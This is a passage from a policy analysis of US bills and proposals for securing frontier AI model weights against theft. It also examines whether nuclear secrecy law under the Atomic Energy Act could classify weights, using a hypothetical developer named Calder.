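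The idea then appeared in larger bills. The version of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, H.R. 5167, that the House Intelligence Committee reported on 28 November 2025 includes section 411, "AI security playbook". On 18 December, the annual defence act became law with section 6601, "Artificial Intelligence security guidance" (2025), which adds a task to the NSA's existing AI security programme. Section 6601 keeps the general purpose of H.R. 3919 but very little of its detail.

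| | H.R. 3919, as introduced | Section 6601, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| What the NSA should help protect | AI that would be a grave threat if stolen, such as AI with expert-level CBRN ability | "Artificial intelligence technologies", with no definition based on capability |
| CBRN weapons | Named in the definition | Not mentioned |
| Model weights | Named | Not named, though they fall within the general wording |
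| Thieves | States and other highly resourced actors | States |
| Sabotage | Not a separate subject | Covered along with theft |
| Security that needs government involvement | The NSA must study it | Not mentioned |
| Deadline | First report in 90 days, final report in 270 | None |
| Publication | A public version is compulsory | The NSA decides who receives it, and it may be classified |
| Duty on developers | None | None |

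Neither text would have imposed obligations on companies, but the dropped definition would have required the NSA's director to decide which kinds of AI are too dangerous to lose. Congress could later have attached a security requirement to that decision. Section 6601 should produce advice on how to defend a model, but it doesn't require anybody to determine which models need the strongest defences. Executive Order 14409 has since given the director a similar job, but it covers only hacking.

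The arguments for the narrower version are reasonable, but they support bringing in the Energy Department and CAISI more than they support leaving the question out. One is that the NSA knows a great deal about how foreign governments break into networks and much less about pathogens, so it would have needed other agencies to judge biological capability. The other is that general guidance is useful to a company whose model hasn't been tested yet.

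### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill still before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, notes that the sponsors went from a 269-page draft to a formal bill in seven weeks, and lists cosponsors from both parties.

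Much of the FRONTIER Act follows California's SB 53, but the bill differs in ways that matter for stolen weights. Its duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties that affect weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Report any theft of weights |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security; have its compliance audited every year |
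| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Have a licensed outside body judge whether its protection is adequate |

The revenue test leaves a gap for companies with little or no revenue. A company that had spent $3 billion on a powerful model but hadn't yet sold anything would have to report a theft, but wouldn't have to publish or follow a framework. Its weights might be worth as much to a thief as those of a company with customers.

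**The weapons clause.** The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does. It uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage and also covers the "storage" of a model. A weapons risk counts only if the model provides "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon, while California's law requires "expert-level assistance."

The federal wording is closer to the idea of uplift, because it depends on what the model adds to what people could already find. It could cover simple coaching for beginners if nobody else offers it. But it is ambiguous about open-weight models. If a free Chinese model gives the same help, a developer could argue that the help is publicly available and its own model therefore poses no catastrophic risk. A separate exclusion for public information applies only where the source is "other than a foundation model".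 This suggests that the drafters wanted to reject that argument, but they didn't repeat the phrase in the weapons clause.

**A possible minimum standard.** A large developer's framework must include information on its "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer. "Nonpublic" is clearer than California's "unreleased" because it plainly covers a model that is on sale even though customers never receive its weights.

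The more important difference is that section 3 would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue regulations with "minimum requirements" for frameworks. The regulations would have to address each required subject, including weight security. Developers would then have to comply with their frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

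The effect depends on what counts as a minimum requirement for a framework. The regulations might only list topics that the document has to discuss, in which case Calder could again promise "access controls appropriate to the sensitivity of our models". Or they might require every framework to promise, for example, that no copy of the weights sits on an unmonitored server. The second reading would give the United States its first general security standard for weights held domestically. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking power "narrow", so a company would probably challenge an ambitious rule in court. If Congress wants a security standard, writing a sentence that authorizes one would be much safer than relying on this power.

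The bill doesn't require the security standard to rise with a model's weapons capability. Each developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and must explain in its framework how it uses them to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary could connect those thresholds to security but doesn't have to.

The bill defines a critical safety incident to include unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying out), even if nobody is hurt. A developer must report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.

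This requirement would fix the worst fault in the three state laws. If a thief copied the weights of Calder's biologically dangerous model in March 2028, Calder would have to tell the federal government that week instead of waiting until somebody made a toxin with them. The report would have to give the date and explain why the event counts as an incident. It would not have to describe what the stolen model can do with pathogens, which officials would most urgently need to know, although the Under Secretary could require that information by regulation.

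State attorneys general could choose to receive the same reports, which would spread sensitive details about a company's defences across more government systems. Critics of the 2023 reporting duty had already raised this problem. The bill does limit access within Commerce to staff who need the information.

**Outside verification.** The yearly audit of a large developer checks whether the company follows its own framework. For very large developers, an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary would also judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. It would have access to unredacted records and systems, and would report at least every six months. If Calder were a very large developer and had published a vague framework, a verifier could object to the office server even though the framework permitted it.

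The benchmark for that judgment accepts mitigation if a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", which is a strange standard for security. Suppose a verifier puts the benefits of Calder's model at $50 billion and the expected harm at $5 billion, mostly because the weights are easy to steal. Deleting the spare copy and restricting access might cost $20 million and cut the expected harm to $1 billion. Those steps would be well worth the money, but the benchmark doesn't require them because the model already passes. A better test would be whether further protection is worth its cost.

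A very large developer must describe what it has done or will do about the verifier's recommendations. Section 5 has no penalty for failing to carry them out, though rejecting advice that the Under Secretary has also read would be risky. The bill leaves the question of when corrective action is compulsory to regulations.

**Emergency orders.** The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a hearing could shorten that period but not extend it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Anyone who violated an order could face a penalty of $10 million per violation per day, and willful violators could face ten years in prison.

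An order can depend on whether "specified safeguards or security measures" are in place. If Calder's model could help with a biological weapon and a theft seemed imminent, the Secretary could therefore forbid Calder to use the model until it had secured the weights. This provision ties weapons capability to weight security, but only in an emergency. The bill also has a drafting gap, because "storage" appears in the definition of catastrophic risk but not in the list of activities that the Secretary may restrict. An order to delete a stored copy would have to be based on some other activity.

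An order could not recall a stolen model, because it would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them, but not a foreign intelligence service. It would normally extend to later models that the developer trained on the restricted model's outputs, so Calder could not avoid the order by distilling its model into a smaller version.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce imposed its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic by private letter. Under the bill, a developer would get written reasons, a hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, conditions for lifting it, and expedited court review. Officials might still try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for an export restriction.

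### What the states would give up

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports the sponsors' main arguments. Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. Representative Scott Franklin stressed that it focuses on a handful of companies. The sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

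To prevent a patchwork of state laws, section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, which suggests that section 9 would apply to existing laws despite the word "new."

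The June draft proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the June draft, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported.

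In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders about federal AI legislation. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, the coalition asked Congress to authorize binding federal safety standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further. It argued that transparency is not enough without binding standards.

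On weight security alone, the states would not lose much under the FRONTIER Act. Its incident rule would cover all thefts, while the state rules it would replace leave out most of them. The federal audit resembles the one in Illinois, and the Under Secretary could try to set a minimum standard, which none of the three states has done. The coalition's worry that weaker federal laws would replace strong state ones is more convincing when applied to the future. A state that later wanted a faster deadline for reporting thefts could not set one, and Congress might take years to update the federal rule.

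Section 9 might leave room for a state law that only required good security, because such a law would not be about disclosure, auditing or reporting. California could perhaps revive SB 1047's requirement for reasonable protection. Developers would surely argue that such a law defeated the purpose of the federal act, and a court might agree.

### Testing duties, a duty of care and Anthropic's draft

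Other proposals deal more with testing or blocking models than with securing them. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Blumenthal argued that companies had rushed unsafe products to market and that a federal body should look for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties.

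The Energy Department would be a sensible place to test models for nuclear capability because it already has the classified information and cleared staff. Mandatory testing would also cover the most worrying developers, who can now decline CAISI's invitation. But finding that Calder's model is dangerous would not secure its weights, and the copy would still be on the office server.

Senators from both parties were also negotiating a broader bill in the autumn of 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it as early as the following week. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington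 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

A duty of care could cover weight security without mentioning it. If Calder knows that its model can help with a biological weapon, leaving the weights where six hundred people can copy them is hard to defend as reasonable. The same conduct might be acceptable for a model with no dangerous skills. Weapons capability would then affect how well a company must protect its weights, without Congress having to define uplift. But a developer might learn what counted as reasonable only after a dispute, so officials would still need to publish guidance.

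In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to a newsletter summary, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), the government could block a release only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from bioweapons, loss of control or a cyberattack. Companies could pay the evaluators who assess them, provided that the payment didn't depend on the results. Only a federal judge could halt a model.

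Requiring a judge's approval protects a company from arbitrary decisions by officials, a protection Anthropic had good reason to want after June. But the draft would do little to prevent theft, because it focuses on the risk from a release, and thieves can take weights months earlier. The government would have no grounds to act against a company with terrible security as long as the release itself posed no imminent risk. The summary describes no duty to secure weights. It does describe overriding certain state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, an idea that had already divided Democrats.

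### Hazard levels with matching safeguards

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy proposal from November 2026 that names no author and isn't yet a bill, makes the clearest link between what a model can do and how well its developer must protect it. It argues that the government should treat AI as it treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, where officials define the hazard and the required safeguards depend on it.

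Under this plan, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and higher levels would require stronger safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as bank examiners do at large banks, with full access to facilities and models. They would check that each model's safeguards match its risk and protect it from "theft and misuse".

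In Calder's case, a test result about biological weapons would place the model at a level with rules on copies, access and monitoring. An examiner inspecting the building could find the office server. No other federal proposal has all of these steps. The Romney bill's standards were compulsory but didn't depend on test results. H.R. 3919 had a definition based on capability but placed no requirements on companies. The FRONTIER Act would let officials tie security requirements to test results but doesn't require them to.

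The proposal draws analogies to the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Both mostly address accidents, such as a release of radioactive material or an infected worker. The Energy Department has a separate system for theft, which grades nuclear material by how much there is and how easily someone could turn it into a weapon. That system is the better analogy for model weights, because it measures how useful the material would be to a thief.

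The difference between a hazard scale and a theft scale matters when similar weights are already public. A model that can help with a pathogen is still hazardous after an equally capable one is published, so a scale based only on hazard would keep requiring expensive protection. A theft scale would lower the requirement, since a weapon maker could download the public model instead. The theft scale would also separate help for beginners from help for experts, because the two attract different thieves.

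Six months also seems too short for the whole scale, because officials can't reliably sort models into levels without an agreed way to measure uplift, and NIST's consultation on that runs until February 2027. They could still publish a basic level straight away, with rules on copies, access and large transfers, and add the higher levels once there are better tests.

Embedding examiners would be expensive, and they would learn enough about each company's defences to become targets. To address fears of government overreach, the document would restrict examiners to national security and give them no role in content moderation or business decisions. That limit would be hard to keep to in practice, because an examiner who delays a model until its weights are secure has affected a business decision. However, banks have long worked under similar supervision, and few people would now let them set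 their own capital requirements.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act, S. 2938 and H.R. 3919 must pass by 3 January or their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. None of them appears to have passed either house by early December. Of the three, H.R. 3919 would add the least to current law, because section 6601 already requires the guidance, though without the CBRN definition.

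Because the FRONTIER Act has sponsors in both parties, a Democrat could lead its reintroduction in the new House. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to become its chair. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles she wants laws and executive action to follow in addressing catastrophic risks and other harms from AI.

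President Trump would have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override a veto. His administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, while many of the groups that want binding federal standards insist on keeping state laws. A narrow bill on weight security might avoid this dispute, because no state currently sets a minimum standard for Congress to preempt. Section 6601 suggests that such a bill could be added to the annual defence act, which nearly always passes and can carry measures that would not get a vote on their own.

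## Nuclear secrecy law and whether model weights could be classified

Nuclear weapons design is the only weapons knowledge that American law makes secret no matter who works it out. The Atomic Energy Act already imposes this secrecy, so officials could in theory apply it to a model's weights without new legislation. The Act would probably fit only in rare cases, and it doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons.

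### Information that is secret from the start

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress kept the wartime atomic bomb project's rigid secrecy controls and named the protected information Restricted Data, according to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*. The 1954 version of the Act, still in force, defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The Energy Department's own definition, in DOE's *Restricted Data*, uses "information" instead of "data".

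Read literally, the definition covers most of nuclear power. Officials narrow it by declassifying information that can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security", the test in *42 U.S.C. § 2162*. Everything else that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, which is why lawyers call it "born secret".

The "born secret" rule for nuclear information applies to private citizens and companies. Zhang and Henderson report in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the government classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed a nuclear bomb on paper from public sources in 1976. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a laser process for enriching uranium that Silex, an Australian company, had developed privately.

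Someone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help another country can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person only had "reason to believe" the data would be used that way. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

### The hydrogen bomb article

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reports that only one court has directly tested the born-secret rule against the First Amendment. In February 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Energy Department an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. Howard Morland had written the article from interviews and public sources. The department replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

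Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March 1979 and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court, W.D. Wisconsin, 1979), he accepted that courts should almost never forbid publication in advance. But the Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that the government could stop a newspaper from printing troop movements in wartime, and Warren thought technical details of the hydrogen bomb were comparable. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish in 1971, because they were about past events and no statute specifically forbade their publication.

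Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry to build. But he worried that it would help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. This is close to an uplift test applied to a government rather than a novice. Warren also weighed the risk of wrongly silencing a magazine, which a court could later correct, against the risk of allowing a publication that contributed to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

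The magazine replied that all of the information was already public. The government argued that the danger came from combining ideas that nobody had published together, and Warren agreed. In June he refused to lift the injunction, even though two government reports on the subject had mistakenly been on open library shelves at Los Alamos. In his second opinion, also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he held that the mistake hadn't put them in the public domain.

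The government dropped the case before a final ruling, after other newspapers published the information. *The H-Bomb Case* reports that the magazine spent six months and nineteen days under court order, and MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* records that the article ran in November 1979. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right, so his opinion binds no other judge. It remains the best available guide to how a court might treat an AI model that assembles a secret from public pieces, but a developer's lawyers could readily argue against it.

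### Ordinary secrets and secret patents

Most government secrets become secret only when an official decides to classify them under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and can classify information only if the government owns or controls it or if it was produced by or for the government. The order's list of subjects that can be classified includes weapons of mass destruction, so it can cover the government's own work on pathogens.

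The order doesn't cover the weights of a model that Calder paid for and trained itself. Lending a copy to CAISI for testing probably wouldn't change that, because the order uses "control" to mean the authority of the agency where the information originated. However, officials could classify their own test results.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventions, but only through patent applications. If a defence agency concludes that publishing an application would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year at a time. The owner can claim compensation. In 1978 the government imposed such an order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, and withdrew it within months, after protests.

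If Calder applied to patent a training method that makes models unusually good at designing proteins, an agency could have the method kept secret. But a patent application explains how an invention works and wouldn't normally include terabytes of weights. Calder could also avoid the procedure by not applying and instead protecting both the method and the weights as trade secrets.

Officials can seek secrecy without any of these laws. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on a National Security Agency effort to slow AI work on encryption, and compared the effort to a secret regulatory regime.

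| | Restricted Data | Executive Order 13526 | Invention Secrecy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nuclear weapons, materials and energy | National security subjects on a list | Inventions in patent applications |
| Who may have created it | Anyone | The government, or someone working for it | Anyone who applies for a patent |
| What makes it secret | The Act itself | An official's decision | An order from the patent office |
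| Chemical and biological weapons | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Weights of a private model | Perhaps, if they contain nuclear secrets | Only if built for the government | Hardly ever |

### A model that can describe a weapon

Suppose Calder trains a model on public text alone. Testers from a national laboratory remove its refusals and find that it can accurately describe part of a nuclear weapon that no public source describes. The printed answer is almost certainly Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would hold the developer liable for such an answer, even if the model had put it together from public sources. They seem too confident, since their view rests mainly on Warren's preliminary ruling, but the developer would still face a real risk of liability.

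It is much less clear whether the weights are Restricted Data too. They are data, and the Act's criminal section covers any information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. A secret document is still secret when compressed or encrypted. If a model has memorised a secret passage and outputs it when prompted, the weights arguably store that passage in another form.

The argument is weaker if the model works out its answer from general physics, because the file then contains an ability, and no description of a weapon exists until somebody asks for one. An example in Warren's opinion supports this distinction, although he used it for another purpose. The physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. His result may have been sensitive, but it would be strange to call his skill at physics Restricted Data. Likewise, Warren's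 order covered Morland's article and the secrets in it, not Morland's ability to work out others. So a capability probably isn't "data concerning" weapons, though the answers it produces can be. No court has considered the question, and testers may not be able to tell whether a model memorized an answer or derived it.

Zhang and Henderson distinguish between open and closed models instead. Open weights might be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear information from them. If a closed model's developer can block such answers, perhaps only the answers are secret, not the weights. This reasoning suits a model sold as a product, but not a stolen copy, which has no filters. It implies that the Act might not cover Calder's file until someone steals it from the company's server.

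They also suggest that only the weights responsible for the nuclear information might be secret. But a model's knowledge is so spread out across its weights that officials would probably have to treat the whole file as secret. Staff without a security clearance would then lose access to it, and Calder might have to stop using its ordinary cloud provider. Those consequences give officials a strong reason not to conclude that the weights of a model with millions of customers are secret.

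Even then, the Act might not require Calder to secure the file. Its criminal provisions punish people who communicate, acquire or tamper with Restricted Data while intending harm or having reason to expect it. Leaving a copy on an office server is careless, but it doesn't clearly violate those provisions. The Energy Department wrote its detailed storage rules for its contractors and others who hold the data with its permission.

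The Act could also discourage testing. After the laboratory's visit, Calder could no longer say it had no reason to believe that its model would reveal anything harmful. Zhang and Henderson add that a developer's public warnings about weapons risk could count against it in the same way. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Calder not to test its model for nuclear knowledge or discuss the danger. Congress could fix this by protecting companies that promptly report such test results.

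### A model trained on secret reports

The government's position is much stronger if a national laboratory takes a copy of Calder's model and trains it further on secret reports on nuclear weapons. The reports are Restricted Data, and language models memorise some of the text they are trained on, so officials should assume the new weights can reproduce parts of the reports. The laboratory would have to guard the altered file as it guards the reports. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services, where the laboratory could store such a file.

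Calder's original weights would be unaffected, because they have never been trained on the reports. But if Calder's engineers used the laboratory's transcripts to improve the commercial model, nuclear secrets could end up in a file that six hundred people can read.

### A model built for the government

Now suppose the Defense Department pays Calder to build a model that identifies unknown pathogens, using only unclassified data. Calder is producing the weights for the government, so an official could classify them under Executive Order 13526. Whether a capability counts as information matters less here, because the government already classifies software and equipment for what they can do. A contract like this is also the most practical way to classify a model for its skill in biology.

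Classifying model weights would require cleared staff, inspections, and approved buildings and computers, so a developer could not keep a spare copy on an ordinary office server. If the weights counted as national defence information, an employee whose gross negligence let someone steal them could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act.

This would apply only to the version built under the contract. If the department just buys access to Calder's ordinary model, Calder hasn't produced those weights for the government and can store them as before unless the contract forbids it.

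### Why biology and chemistry have no Restricted Data

In 1946 most of the information about atomic bombs that was worth keeping secret had come from one government project. But chemistry and biology had been open sciences for generations, and medicine, farming and industry depended on them. A law that made secret "all data concerning" the manufacture of biological weapons would cover much of what microbiologists publish about how pathogens grow and spread.

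Nothing limits the making of biological weapons as effectively as the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium limits the making of nuclear weapons. Secrecy would therefore also be more valuable in biology, but far harder to impose on thousands of laboratories around the world.

Officials have therefore mostly had to ask researchers and journals to withhold dangerous details. In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and a federal advisory board urged the journals to leave out key details. The board changed its mind the following spring, and the journals published the work. During the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists had already warned Warren that recombinant DNA, then a new technique, might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish.

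The resulting law is badly matched to the risk from AI. It is strictest about nuclear weapons, where a model's advice matters least, and it doesn't apply to the biological knowledge in Calder's weights.

### A nuclear filter for a commercial model

Secrecy law kept Anthropic from judging alone whether its Claude models contained dangerous information about nuclear weapons, because the facts needed to check their answers are secret. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose staff spent a year testing the models in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic and the NNSA were also looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings.

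The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate questions about weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with the company's staff. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. To protect users' privacy, the company tested it on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right.

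These three figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning, which leaves around 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%. Real conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare, so even a much lower rate would produce more false alarms than correct detections. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second step, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

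This arrangement dealt with the secrecy problem because the company could build a useful filter without learning the secrets behind it. But like any filter separate from the model, it would not prevent misuse of a stolen copy of Claude. There is no public sign that the Energy Department treated Claude's weights as Restricted Data.

### Who has proposed classifying weights

As of early December 2026, no federal order or leading bill appears to classify the weights of privately built models. The closest proposals come mostly from researchers, and several would classify something else or nothing.

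Mark and Scher examine a law, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would classify dangerous AI research, though they don't say it should take priority over other policies. For model weights, they discuss licences for release rather than classification. They conclude that no agency now has the power to classify AI research and that Congress would have to grant it. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set thresholds for when a model raises questions under the existing Act, and to tell developers how to test for them. They also doubt whether restricting information will still work once ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets.

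AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a hypothetical government project that would keep weights in data centres built like the secure rooms where officials read classified documents, but it makes no legal proposal. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* borrows hazard levels from nuclear regulation but does not adopt its secrecy rules.

The main legal objection to restricting model weights is the First Amendment. The Abundance Institute, in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), and CDT (2024), a digital rights group, both told the government that the amendment limits how far officials can restrict open models. The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who needed the State Department's permission to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. A federal court held that his source code was speech because people can read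 it. Mark and Scher think weights are more like machine-readable object code, and so probably aren't protected. An essay on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, also argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system to be safe.

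If weights are speech, a ban on publishing them might have to meet a test like the one Warren applied, which requires direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A licensing system might face an easier test. Mark and Scher point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, and they think the same reasoning would fit AI help with biological weapons well. But this dispute concerns developers who want to publish their weights. A company that keeps its weights private isn't using them to say anything, so requiring it to secure them raises little or no free-speech problem.

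Keeping research secret has worked before. Mark and Scher recall that in 1940 physicists in the United States held back a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But Brundage warns in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that dividing up information about models leaves fewer people looking at each problem and may slow progress. Classifying research methods would do much more of this harm than classifying weights, because most researchers can work with a model without being able to copy it.

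**Open weights.** Microsoft (2026), in a letter defending open-weight models, argues that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem rather than on one leading model. Classifying a model would bar its publication but couldn't recall copies already published. *The Progressive* was able to print its article because others had revealed the secret first. Under Warren's second opinion, information can stay legally secret after it leaks. If an open Chinese model could describe a weapon, Americans who had downloaded it might therefore possess Restricted Data without knowing it, while the rest of the world used the model freely. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) makes the related point that export controls have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods.

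Security clearances normally go only to American citizens and can take months. Classifying the weights would shut out foreign employees, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic did. It would also shut out every American without a clearance, perhaps including most of the people who know how to run the model safely. Supporters can answer that few employees need to read the weights file itself. Without classifying anything, Congress could require background checks for those few and make everyone else use the model through an interface that prevents copying. Calder's six hundred employees could then keep working, whatever their nationality.
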